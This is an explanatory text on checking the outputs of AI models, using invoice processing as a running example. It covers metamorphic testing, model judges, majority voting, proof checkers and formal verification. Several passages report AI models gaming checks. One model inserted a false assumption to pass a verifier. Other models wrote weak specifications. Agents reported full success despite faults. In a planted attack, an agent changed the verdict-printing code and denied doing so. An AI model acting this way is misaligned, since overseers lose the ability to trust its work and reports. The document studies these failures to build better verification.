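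### Metamorphic testing

In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs change when the tester changes the input in a known way. If the company rotates a scanned invoice by two degrees, the model's total must stay the same. If it edits a copy so that one untaxed item and the printed total both go up by €100, the model's total must also go up by €100. The tester doesn't need to know the correct total in either case. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a tester can write such a rule once and then apply it to millions of unlabelled inputs.

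Formally, a metamorphic relation is an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model, x₁ is the original invoice and x₂ is the altered one. For the rotation test, R_in means x₂ is x₁ rotated slightly, and R_out means the model's two totals are equal. The tester runs the model on both invoices and reports a violation if R_in holds and R_out does not. At least one of the two outputs must then be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

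Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how well this works on text. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on three models from 2023 and 2024, in tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The models violated the relation being tested in about 18% of 561,267 tests. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could also see what the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, because the model made the same mistake both times. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The method therefore exposed only about a quarter of the wrong original answers, although it also found errors on altered inputs that the labels could not reveal.

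The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from alterations that changed the input too much. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile but still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from comparing free text. For example, a model might call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in another, and both are correct. Random variation also contributed, and only 28% of the violations recurred in all ten runs of the same test.

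Some of these problems don't arise with invoices, because two totals are either equal or not. With contract summaries, someone still has to decide whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing.

Missed faults are harder to avoid. If the model returns the amount due after a deposit instead of the full total, it will do so at every angle of rotation, so rotating the invoice won't expose the fault. A tester can write a relation that does, requiring the total to stay the same when the deposit changes on a copy of the invoice, but someone has to think of the fault first.

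### A second model as judge

The company could give another model the contract and the summary and ask it whether the summary is accurate and complete. A model judge can assess any text and costs much less than a lawyer. But its verdict is also a model output that nobody has checked.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models, then compared the grades with those from the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it gave them no credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own provider. Checking a summary against a contract is easier than answering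 exam questions from memory, so a judge may do better there, but it will still approve errors it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of model and judge on cases with known answers. Suppose clerks find that a judge rejects a share d of the invoice model's wrong outputs and a share a of its right ones. If the judge rejects a share j of a new batch, the estimated error rate is

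r = (j − a) ÷ (d − a)

Suppose a judge rejects 70% of wrong invoices (d) and 1% of correct ones (a). If it rejects 238 of 10,000 invoices, that implies 200 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. Of the 238 rejected invoices, 140 are wrong and 98 are correct.

The correction works only while d and a stay the same. Suppose the provider updates the invoice model, and the judge now detects only 40% of its mistakes because they resemble the judge's own. If 200 outputs are still wrong, the judge will reject about 178 invoices. The formula then gives an error rate of 1.1%, so the company will think the update nearly halved its errors, even though the true error rate hasn't changed.

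### Tests written by a model

Developers also ask models to write tests, including the expected results. How well this works depends heavily on whether the model starts from a description of what the program should do or from the program's code.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote plain-language requirements for what the repaired code should do. Five models then wrote an oracle from each description without seeing any code. The researchers compared these oracles with their own on a set of test cases. On average, DeepSeek-V3's oracles agreed with the researchers' 89% of the time, Llama-3's 87%, Qwen-3's 84%, Gemma-3n's 71% and Mistral-7B's 66%. All five models were perfect on a bug about time zones, but none did well on a rule that chose a number's type by counting its digits.

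The study is a pilot with ten bugs and fairly old models, and its averages leave out oracles that did not compile. Even so, an oracle that is wrong on one test in ten is poorly suited to checking a model that is wrong on one invoice in a hundred, because most of its alarms will be false. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-generated test suites caught at most about 30% of a set of faults chosen for their difficulty, even when the models had explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults.

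Tests based on existing code have a worse problem, because the model may treat the code's mistakes as intended behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, checked for the faulty behaviour and would fail if anyone repaired it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and ordinary test generators would have discarded those because they keep only tests that the current code passes. Most of the harmful tests still enforced the faulty behaviour after several later changes to the project.

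Suppose a payments program reads "1.240" as one euro and 24 cents, and a programmer asks a model to write tests for it. The model may write a test that expects €1.24. A programmer who later adds support for the continental style, in which "1.240" means 1,240 euros, will see the test fail and may conclude that the new code is wrong.

### The arithmetic of voting

The company could instead send every invoice to three models and accept the total that at least two of them return. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of invoices, the errors are independent, and wrong models always return the same wrong total. The chance of a wrong majority is

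3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose all three models fail together on 3% of invoices, perhaps because the layout is misleading. Each model also errs on another 2% of all invoices, and these errors fall independently among the remaining 97%. The majority is then wrong on about 3.1% of invoices, although each model is as accurate as before.

| Per 10,000 invoices | Independent errors | All three fail together on 3% |
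|---|---|---|
| One model alone is wrong | 500 | 500 |
| The majority is wrong | about 73 | about 312 |
| All three agree on a wrong total | about 1 | about 300 |
| All three agree on the right total | about 8,574 | about 9,112 |

The models in the right-hand column agree more often, so they look more trustworthy to someone who sees only the votes. But about 3.2% of their unanimous answers are wrong, compared with about one in 7,000 when errors are independent. Voting can't remove this kind of error, called a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate components fail at once.

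### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this question long before language models existed, when they used several separately written versions of one program, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Students at two universities wrote the versions, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

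The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, yet eight failed at once on some inputs. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem even when they work alone. The students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest.

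Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment's result has held up in a new setting. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 23 models working through five programming tools, in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs shared one geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large for a long, flat triangle. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same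 inputs.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting that one program. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so a group of three improved less on a typical program. 27 of the 48 programs never failed at all, so a developer who could identify one of them would not need a vote. The acceptance tests were not enough to identify one, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests.

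### Shared errors among language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that twelve mostly small and medium-sized models wrote for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs that passed some basic tests, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number is F₁F₂/T, so two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and this figure rose to 72% on extreme inputs such as the largest permitted numbers.

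Taking the majority answer of three programs raised the chance of solving a problem completely from 88% to 90%, and using five raised it to 91%. These gains were less than half of what they would have been if the programs' errors had been independent. Three programs from different models captured 44% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for three programs from one model. Varying the prompt made hardly any difference. No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of its problems completely. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%.

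The reliability of a vote also depends on whether models that fail on the same question choose the same wrong answer. If three models return three different totals, there is no majority and the program can pass the invoice to a clerk. Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers match in two public collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since many models would choose the same tempting wrong option, or the same correct option that the answer key mistakenly marks wrong.

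Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures. Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed on the same input, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Better models could fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer when they do. A company that uses voting needs to know both rates for its own invoices.

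Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to judging a summary. The models' differences from the human scores correlated at roughly 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models err alike, because an odd human score for a CV would make every model appear to err in the same direction.

### Two calculations that shared one misreading

Separate programs can also produce the same wrong answer because they share a definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes such a failure in Rovai's own project, which compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Two programs each calculated the same seven counts. One read the source files in Python, and the other queried a database of more than two million facts derived from those files. The project would stop if the programs disagreed on any count.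 They agreed on all seven, and Rovai published them, but three were wrong.

The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. The published figure was 932, and the best later estimate is 220. Both calculations of the published figure used the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit", including codes for events such as docking. For example, one catalogue's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. These records were consistent, but both calculations counted them as a disagreement. Rovai's first correction, 261, was also wrong, because he misread the codes for explosions and collisions.

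Rovai then gave three Claude models the faulty code and asked them to write another calculation of the count. In most of the trials he asked for an independent one, and in some he forbade them to share any code with the original. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned the wrong figure, 932. In 30 of the trials he included the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, and 29 of those programs gave the wrong figure. The new programs had different names and comments but used the same interpretation of the codes as the original. The experiment covers one task and one family of models, but it shows that asking for an independent program may achieve little.

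The payments company would have the same weakness if it sent one prompt to three models. If the prompt asks for "the total" and the company wants the amount before a deposit, all three may return the amount due. If the scan is missing its second page, all three would read the same incomplete scan. Using models from different providers would not help with either fault, because both are in what the company sent.

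### What agreement is evidence of

When two models return €8,412.37 for the same invoice, it is very unlikely that each misread a digit at random, since random misreadings seldom give the same amount to the cent. Agreement is therefore good evidence against errors peculiar to one model, but weak evidence against errors caused by a misleading page or prompt, or learned by both models from similar training data. To find out how common these shared errors are, clerks have to read a random sample of the invoices on which the models agree, because checking only the disagreements would never reveal them.

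Voting lowers the error rate when the models are about equally accurate and many of their errors are not shared. It can raise the error rate when one model is much better than the others. Suppose one model is wrong on 1% of a company's invoices and the other two on 5%, and those two make the same mistake on 3%. They will outvote the better model on that 3%, so the company would do better using the best model alone. The company should therefore measure each model separately first, as Nogueira and colleagues also advise.

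Redundancy is often more useful for detecting an error than for choosing an answer. When two programs disagree, a system that has a safe state can switch to it without determining which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly and land safely without it. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red.

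The company could use two models in the same way and have clerks read every invoice on which the models disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 500 invoices a month, and on 300 of those both return the same wrong total. If each model's other 200 errors fall on different invoices, the models disagree on 400. Checking these costs €800, and if the clerks make no mistakes, the number of wrong payments falls from 500 to 300. At €40 per wrong payment, the company avoids €8,000 in losses, minus the clerks' €800 and the price of the second model, even though the models share most of their errors.

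## Checking each output before it is used

Voting and model judges make a developer rely on more models. Some tasks allow a better approach, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, a model or a lucky guess.

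A checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output and is simpler than whatever produced it. A checker is sound if it accepts only correct outputs. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proves that if a system uses only outputs that a sound checker has accepted, every output the system uses is correct, whatever generated it. This holds even if the model is bad or is updated without notice. A sound checker may also reject correct outputs, but this only wastes time.

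Priami also shows that retrying is safe under these conditions. If each new attempt has at least a chance p of acceptance, however the earlier ones failed, then n attempts all fail with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one half, ten attempts all fail less than once in 1,000 times. All of this requires a sound checker, and Priami notes that tests and model judges usually justify only a weaker, probabilistic claim.

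### Formats, sums and registers

The weakest check is a required format. Before the software picks each fragment of the answer, it removes the options that would break the format, so the total always comes back as a number. But the number can still be wrong, such as 84000.00 instead of 8400.00. A strict format can also cause errors, because a model that is allowed to return only a number has to return one even when a coffee stain covers the total. The company should therefore also allow the value "unreadable".

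Arithmetic checks catch more errors if the company asks the model for more figures than it needs. If the model also returns the line amounts and the net amount, the program can test whether the lines add up to the net amount, whether the tax is the right percentage of it, and whether the net amount and tax add up to the total. An invoice with a net amount of €7,000 and tax of €1,400 can't have a total of €84,000. These checks also catch a model returning the amount due after a deposit instead of the total, an error that voting can miss.

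These sums compare the model's numbers with one another, not with the page. A model that misreads one line may also return a total that fits the misreading. The program can therefore also use records outside the model's answer to check that the supplier is in the register, that the order exists and that it belongs to that supplier.

An error can pass all of these checks. Suppose a supplier takes back the goods from an order worth €8,400 and sends a credit note. The note is labelled "Credit note" in small type at the top and lists the original lines without minus signs. The company books credit notes as negative amounts, so the total should be −8,400, but the model returns 8,400. The total is a number, the sums are right, and the supplier and the order both exist. The company therefore pays the supplier €8,400, although the supplier owes it that amount. A rule against paying for an order twice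 might stop this payment, but it would also stop legitimate instalments.

| Check | What acceptance establishes | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Required format | The total is a number | €84,000 instead of €8,400 |
| Sums | The model's amounts agree with one another | A misread line with a total to match |
| Register and orders | The supplier and the order exist and belong together | A credit note treated as an invoice |
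| Certificate for a formal claim | The claim is true | A mistake in how somebody stated the claim |

Retrying is risky because the first three checks are not sound. Suppose they reject 60 of a month's 100 wrong outputs. If clerks process those 60 invoices, 40 wrong payments remain. If the program sends the 60 back to the model and 30 of the new outputs are still wrong, the checks will accept about 12 of them, and the company makes 52 wrong payments. Clerks then process only the 18 invoices that fail again, which saves €84 in their time, but the 12 extra errors cost €480.

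### A certificate that no solution exists

A solver is a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of conditions. Anyone can check a solution it finds against the list, but when it reports that none exists, there is no solution to check. Security analysts often need this second kind of answer, for example that no route through a network lets an attacker in. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, therefore has solvers supply a certificate, extra data that lets a checker confirm the answer.

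Philipp's small example has four conditions on two statements, x and y. Let x be "the company pays invoice A" and y be "the company pays invoice B". A confused treasurer has given these instructions:

1. Pay A or pay B (x ∨ y).
2. Pay A or do not pay B (x ∨ ¬y).
3. Do not pay A or pay B (¬x ∨ y).
4. Do not pay A or do not pay B (¬x ∨ ¬y).

The certificate has two steps, each with a hint that lists the conditions it uses, in order. Step 5 is "pay A", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that the company does not pay A. Condition 1 then requires paying B, but condition 2 forbids it, so the company must pay A. Step 6 is a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Step 5 requires paying A, condition 3 then requires paying B, and condition 4 forbids paying both, so no payment plan satisfies the treasurer.

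With two invoices, a clerk could try all four plans. With 300 invoices there are 2³⁰⁰ plans, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A solver needs ingenious search methods for such problems, and programs that use them have bugs. Instead of searching, the checker looks up the conditions that each hint names, so it can be small enough for somebody to prove it correct. If the solver made a mistake or the certificate is a forgery, some step fails.

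### From proof-carrying code to proofs written by models

In 1997 George Necula applied this idea to whole programs and called it proof-carrying code. As *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes it, the user of a program sets a safety policy, and the untrusted producer has to supply a proof that the code satisfies it. The user runs a proof checker and doesn't need to know the producer.

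Checking a formal proof took little effort, but writing a large one took experts years, so few companies attempted it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005 that used Rocq, a program for writing and checking such proofs. Georges Gonthier's proof that four colours are enough for any map took about 60,000 lines, and the CompCert project produced a C compiler with a proof of correctness.

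Language models have changed how much work it takes to write a formal proof. They invent things, but Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that this does no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid one and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove the theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 129 pages. Lean has checked the proof, so nobody has to read those lines to know that it is valid.

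The same method works on software that people use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had Google DeepMind's agents prove security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof.

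These proofs concern the machine code itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes similar work on a complete Linux program for ordinary PC processors. One advantage, Leip explains, is that nobody has to trust the compiler. Ken Thompson's altered compiler could hide a password from anyone who read the source code, but the password would still be in the binary, so a proof that only registered users can log in would fail.

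### Philipp's checkers

Verus, a program that verifies Rust code, leaves the proof checking to a solver called z3. Verus translates the code and its specification into queries that test whether any input breaks the specification, and it accepts the code if z3 answers "no" to every query. The developer therefore has to trust both z3 and the translator, which are large programs that change often. A model rewarded for passing the verifier may also learn to cheat. Philipp cites one that learned to insert a false assumption, from which anything can be proved.

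Philipp's system accepts z3's answer only with a certificate that a verified checker has approved. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything in it: 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle, 87,245 lines of Rust for three fast checkers, and the changes that make existing solvers produce certificates. Nearly every kind of certificate has two checkers, which different agents wrote with different tools. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications (2,546 lines of Isabelle and 2,538 lines that restate them for Verus). No person reviewed the code or the proofs. After the review, the system blocked the agents from changing the specifications.

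Verus sent z3 3,726 queries while verifying 20 Rust packages, and the system certified all of z3's answers. Both checkers approved 3,710 of them. The other 16 concerned binary numbers of fixed length, for which only one checker exists. The system also confirmed that each query matched Verus's intermediate version of the code. All this took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus needed. Three of the packages were the system's own checkers, and the other 17 were tutorial examples and small tests. Philipp did not choose them to represent other people's software.

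The other large test used clingo, a solver for planning and scheduling problems. In 15,693 runs, clingo reported that it had found a solution, that it had found the best one possible, or that none existed. Both checkers accepted its proof in 15,662 of those runs. The other 31 produced no valid proof, so their answers don't count as verified.

Philipp also found faults in three established proof checkers and five solvers. The checker drat-trim treats a number that begins with a zero as octal (base 8), so it read "not 010" as "not 8" and accepted a proof that two compatible conditions contradict each other. The solver clasp, which is part of clingo, reported a solution as the best when a better one existed. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. If a user assumed x = 1, withdrew it and then assumed x = 2, Sundance reported a contradiction and supplied a proof. Philipp's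 own checker for that type of proof accepted it, because it was valid for a problem the user had not posed. A checker therefore has to read the original problem, not the solver's version of it.

The agents' work had faults too, and their own tests missed them. Four of six independent reviews of the rules for matching queries to code found errors, although the agents' program had reported full success every time. One reviewer constructed a false query that the system matched and certified. In an early version of one checker, swapping two exit commands would have made the program print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and Verus would still have accepted the program.

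When Philipp attacked the finished system with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary programs that enforce rules on the agents had six gaps. One program blocked agents from changing specifications with their editing tools but not with simple shell commands. In another attack, an agent instructed to deceive changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but agents could still deliberately disable the safeguards because both run under the same user account.

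Every result comes with a list of what the user still has to trust:

| Still trusted | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The specifications and their Verus versions | Review by a person and by other agents |
| Isabelle's core and its code generator | Long use; the core is small |
| The compilers | The two checkers in each pair use different ones |
| The front end and standard library of Verus | Philipp knows of three bugs in the front end that let false statements through, but none affects these results |
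| About 7,300 lines of code for reading inputs and running the checkers | Duplicate versions and planted errors; no person has read it |
| The code that prints the verdict | The system blocks changes to it |
| The program that prepares problems for clingo's solver | Nothing in the system; certificates begin after this step |
| The tools that police the agents | The planted attacks, which they now stop |

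The system also assumes that the hardware, the operating system and the build machine are sound. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes. Separate programs check the proofs, so shared mistakes do little damage there, but nothing similar protects the specifications.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in compiled form. The libraries' developers had not designed them for proof. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz-testing open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes.

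OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, explains how the researchers turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test runs a library on some inputs and checks that it does not crash. The corresponding theorem is that the library does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. Claude wrote about 600,000 lines of Rocq for each binary. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents.

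According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover only 239 places where a fuzz test calls a library, within a model of one type of processor and of Linux. Each theorem establishes only that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library that turned every €8,400 into €84,000 would still satisfy the theorem if the program ended normally. The proofs are valuable because they rule out a class of faults that attackers often exploit, but they aren't evidence that a library returns correct results.

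The researchers could prove the absence of crashes for so many libraries because not crashing means the same thing for every library. To prove that a library gives correct results, somebody first has to write down what correct means for that library. People had already done this for the compression library zlib, and OpenNET mentions that Claude proved that a version of it follows the published standard. Most faults in ordinary business software break rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such faults rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of having models look for these faults, and the simplest worked best.

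### Cryptographic certificates for single actions

Proof-carrying code certifies a program before anyone runs it. Gabbay proposes certificates for individual actions, such as an AI agent's approval of an invoice. A company writes its policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns the formula into a polynomial that equals zero if the policy holds and is positive if it does not. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

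Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the net amount n and the tax t add up to the total T, and either the total equals the amount of the order, O, or a manager has approved it (a = 1). The policy becomes

(n + t − T)² + (T − O)² × (a − 1)² = 0

With a net amount of €7,000, tax of €1,400, and a total and an order of €8,400 each, every bracket that matters is zero. If the agent tries to pay €84,000, the first square alone is more than five billion. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has values making the expression zero. The bank or auditor can check the proof quickly without repeating the calculation, and the company can keep values such as its order prices confidential.

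This is still a proposal, and Gabbay describes the practical version as work in progress. Its main use would be between parties who don't trust each other, since a company that runs both the agent and the payments program can evaluate the formula directly. The certificate also depends on the values the agent supplies. If the model has misread a credit note as an invoice, the polynomial is still zero and the proof is still valid.

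### Specifications that are wrong or too weak

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalise a toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, they consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the specification and model of the software that somebody chose. Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

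In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how well models detect a bad specification. They collected 3,234 pairs of a requirement in English and a formal statement of it, some faithful and some not. In one pair, the English requirement was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the formal contract described removing the last. The Dafny verifier correctly accepted the code in all 182 mismatched Dafny pairs, because each program met its contract.

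When asked directly whether the two statements in each Dafny pair agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the mismatches that the researchers had created by altering the English. Amster and colleagues suspected that reading "sort a list" first biases a model toward finding sorting in the contract. Their tool therefore has one model translate the contract into English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the two English texts. With this tool, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs rose from 80–84% to 88–93%, depending on the formal language. In a related version of the tool, the strongest judge did almost as well when asked a single well-informed question, so better models may make the extra step unnecessary. Even at the best of these rates, the tool would miss several of every hundred bad specifications.

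A weak specification is also easier to satisfy, so a model that has to write both the specification and the proof may end up writing a weak one. Danial and Khan (2026) saw this in *TrustedCode* when Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, tried to verify ten short Python programs. When it could not prove a complex condition, it fell back on the simplest specification available. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model had to specify that two numbers share no factor other than 1, but wrote only that they are not both even. A program could return 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, and still pass verification.

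Developers can test a specification as they would test a program. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes earlier work that turns each test case into a small theorem about the specification. For sorting, one theorem is that an empty list is not an acceptable answer for the list 3, 1, 2. If the specification lacks the clause about keeping the same elements, the proof fails and the programmer sees the gap. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), tests of this kind catch errors in specifications that model judges miss. The tests cover only cases that somebody thought of, so a person who knows the business still has to read the specification. For the company, that might be a few pages on how to treat deposits, credit notes and foreign tax, which a bookkeeper can review.

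### Moving the model from run time to build time

A developer can often change a task so that a checker can catch more errors. The payments program might require the model to return, with each amount, the exact text it took the amount from and that text's position on the page. If the PDF contains text and not just an image, ordinary code can confirm that "8,400.00" is at that position, on the same line as the word "Total". This catches invented amounts and misread digits, but it misses an amount copied correctly from the wrong line.

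The company can also prove limits on what its payments program does with any output from the model. For example, it could prove that the program never sends a payment above three times the supplier's usual amount without a clerk's approval. The proof is about the company's own code and holds for every value the model might return, so it remains valid if the provider replaces the model.

The largest gain comes from having the model write a program that runs without it, and this can work for more than structured data files. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 invoices a month are PDFs from 50 suppliers whose layouts seldom change. A model can write an extraction program for each layout, using invoices from the first half of last year. The company then tests the programs on the 36,000 invoices from the second half, whose correct fields are already in its audited accounts. This takes hardly any of the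 clerks' time, and if there are no errors, the 3/n rule puts the failure probability for this mix of invoices below 1 in 12,000. The programs must reject any page that doesn't fit the expected layout, so that invoices in a new design go back to the model or to a clerk.

Some parts of these programs have complete specifications. For example, the part that reads amounts must return exactly the amount written, for every amount from €0.01 to €9,999,999.99 in the supplier's number style. A program that meets this specification won't read "1.240" as one euro and 24 cents, provided the company has recorded the right style for the supplier. A prover can establish that the program meets the specification for all amounts at once, and a computer could even test each of the roughly one billion amounts.

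Mistakes in code are also easier to notice than mistakes in data. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, points out that if a model invents a function, the program fails as soon as somebody runs it, while an invented fact in prose can go unnoticed. An invented total can go unnoticed in the same way. Willison also warns that tidy code that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing, so the developer has to try it out.

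The test results for the extraction programs will still apply even if the provider withdraws the model that wrote them. But the programs may reduce errors only modestly, because models read clean PDFs better than other invoices. If only 20 of the month's 100 wrong outputs came from those 6,000 invoices, the other 80 would remain. The company's main gain is that it has to retest and monitor the model on 4,000 invoices a month instead of 10,000.

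### Tasks that have no checker

This redesign is impossible for tasks that nobody can write a program for, even with a model's help, such as processing photographed and handwritten invoices. It is wasteful for invoices from a supplier who sends only two a year, because somebody would have to test a new program that saves €4 of a clerk's time.

The finance director's contract summaries are even harder to check. The company can require an exact quotation for every statement in a summary, and a program can confirm that each quotation appears in the contract. This catches invented clauses, but not the omission of important ones. Whether a clause matters depends on the company's plans and how long it expects to need the supplier. Advice on whether to sign depends on the same things, so no certificate could prove it right, and the company needs a person's judgement or some other reason to believe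 the model.

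## Measuring confidence and passing doubtful cases to a person

Having a clerk read every invoice would cost as much as doing without the model. If the company could tell which outputs were doubtful, it could send only those to the clerks and let the program pay the rest. Engineers call it abstention when a system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, because confidence in an output is too low.

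Abstention requires a confidence score for each output. A good score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is also calibrated, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. Researchers often measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than tossing a coin. A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, for example if every value is 30 points too high.

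### Where the score comes from

The least demanding method is to ask the model, in the same request, to rate its confidence in each total from 0 to 100. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that this number may reflect a way of speaking learned in training, so the wording of the prompt can change it. Asking for several candidate totals, with a probability for each, can reduce overconfidence. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's outputs, and none was best in every setting.

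A developer can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text, if the API returns them. Multiplying the probabilities of the fragments in "1,240.00" gives the probability of that total. But many services withhold them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the version of its API that accepts programs written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for these probabilities. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list whenever the request required a fixed output format, which a payments program needs. The probabilities can also mislead, because a model that reaches a wrong total in its written reasoning will assign that total a probability close to 1 when copying it into the answer.

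The remaining method is to send the same invoice several times at a temperature above zero and see how often the totals agree. Five readings cost five times as much as one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this with stated confidence on 17 sets of questions, using three medium-sized models with published weights. They also tried a simple average of the two signals:

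score = ½ × (share of samples that agree) + ½ × (average stated confidence of those samples)

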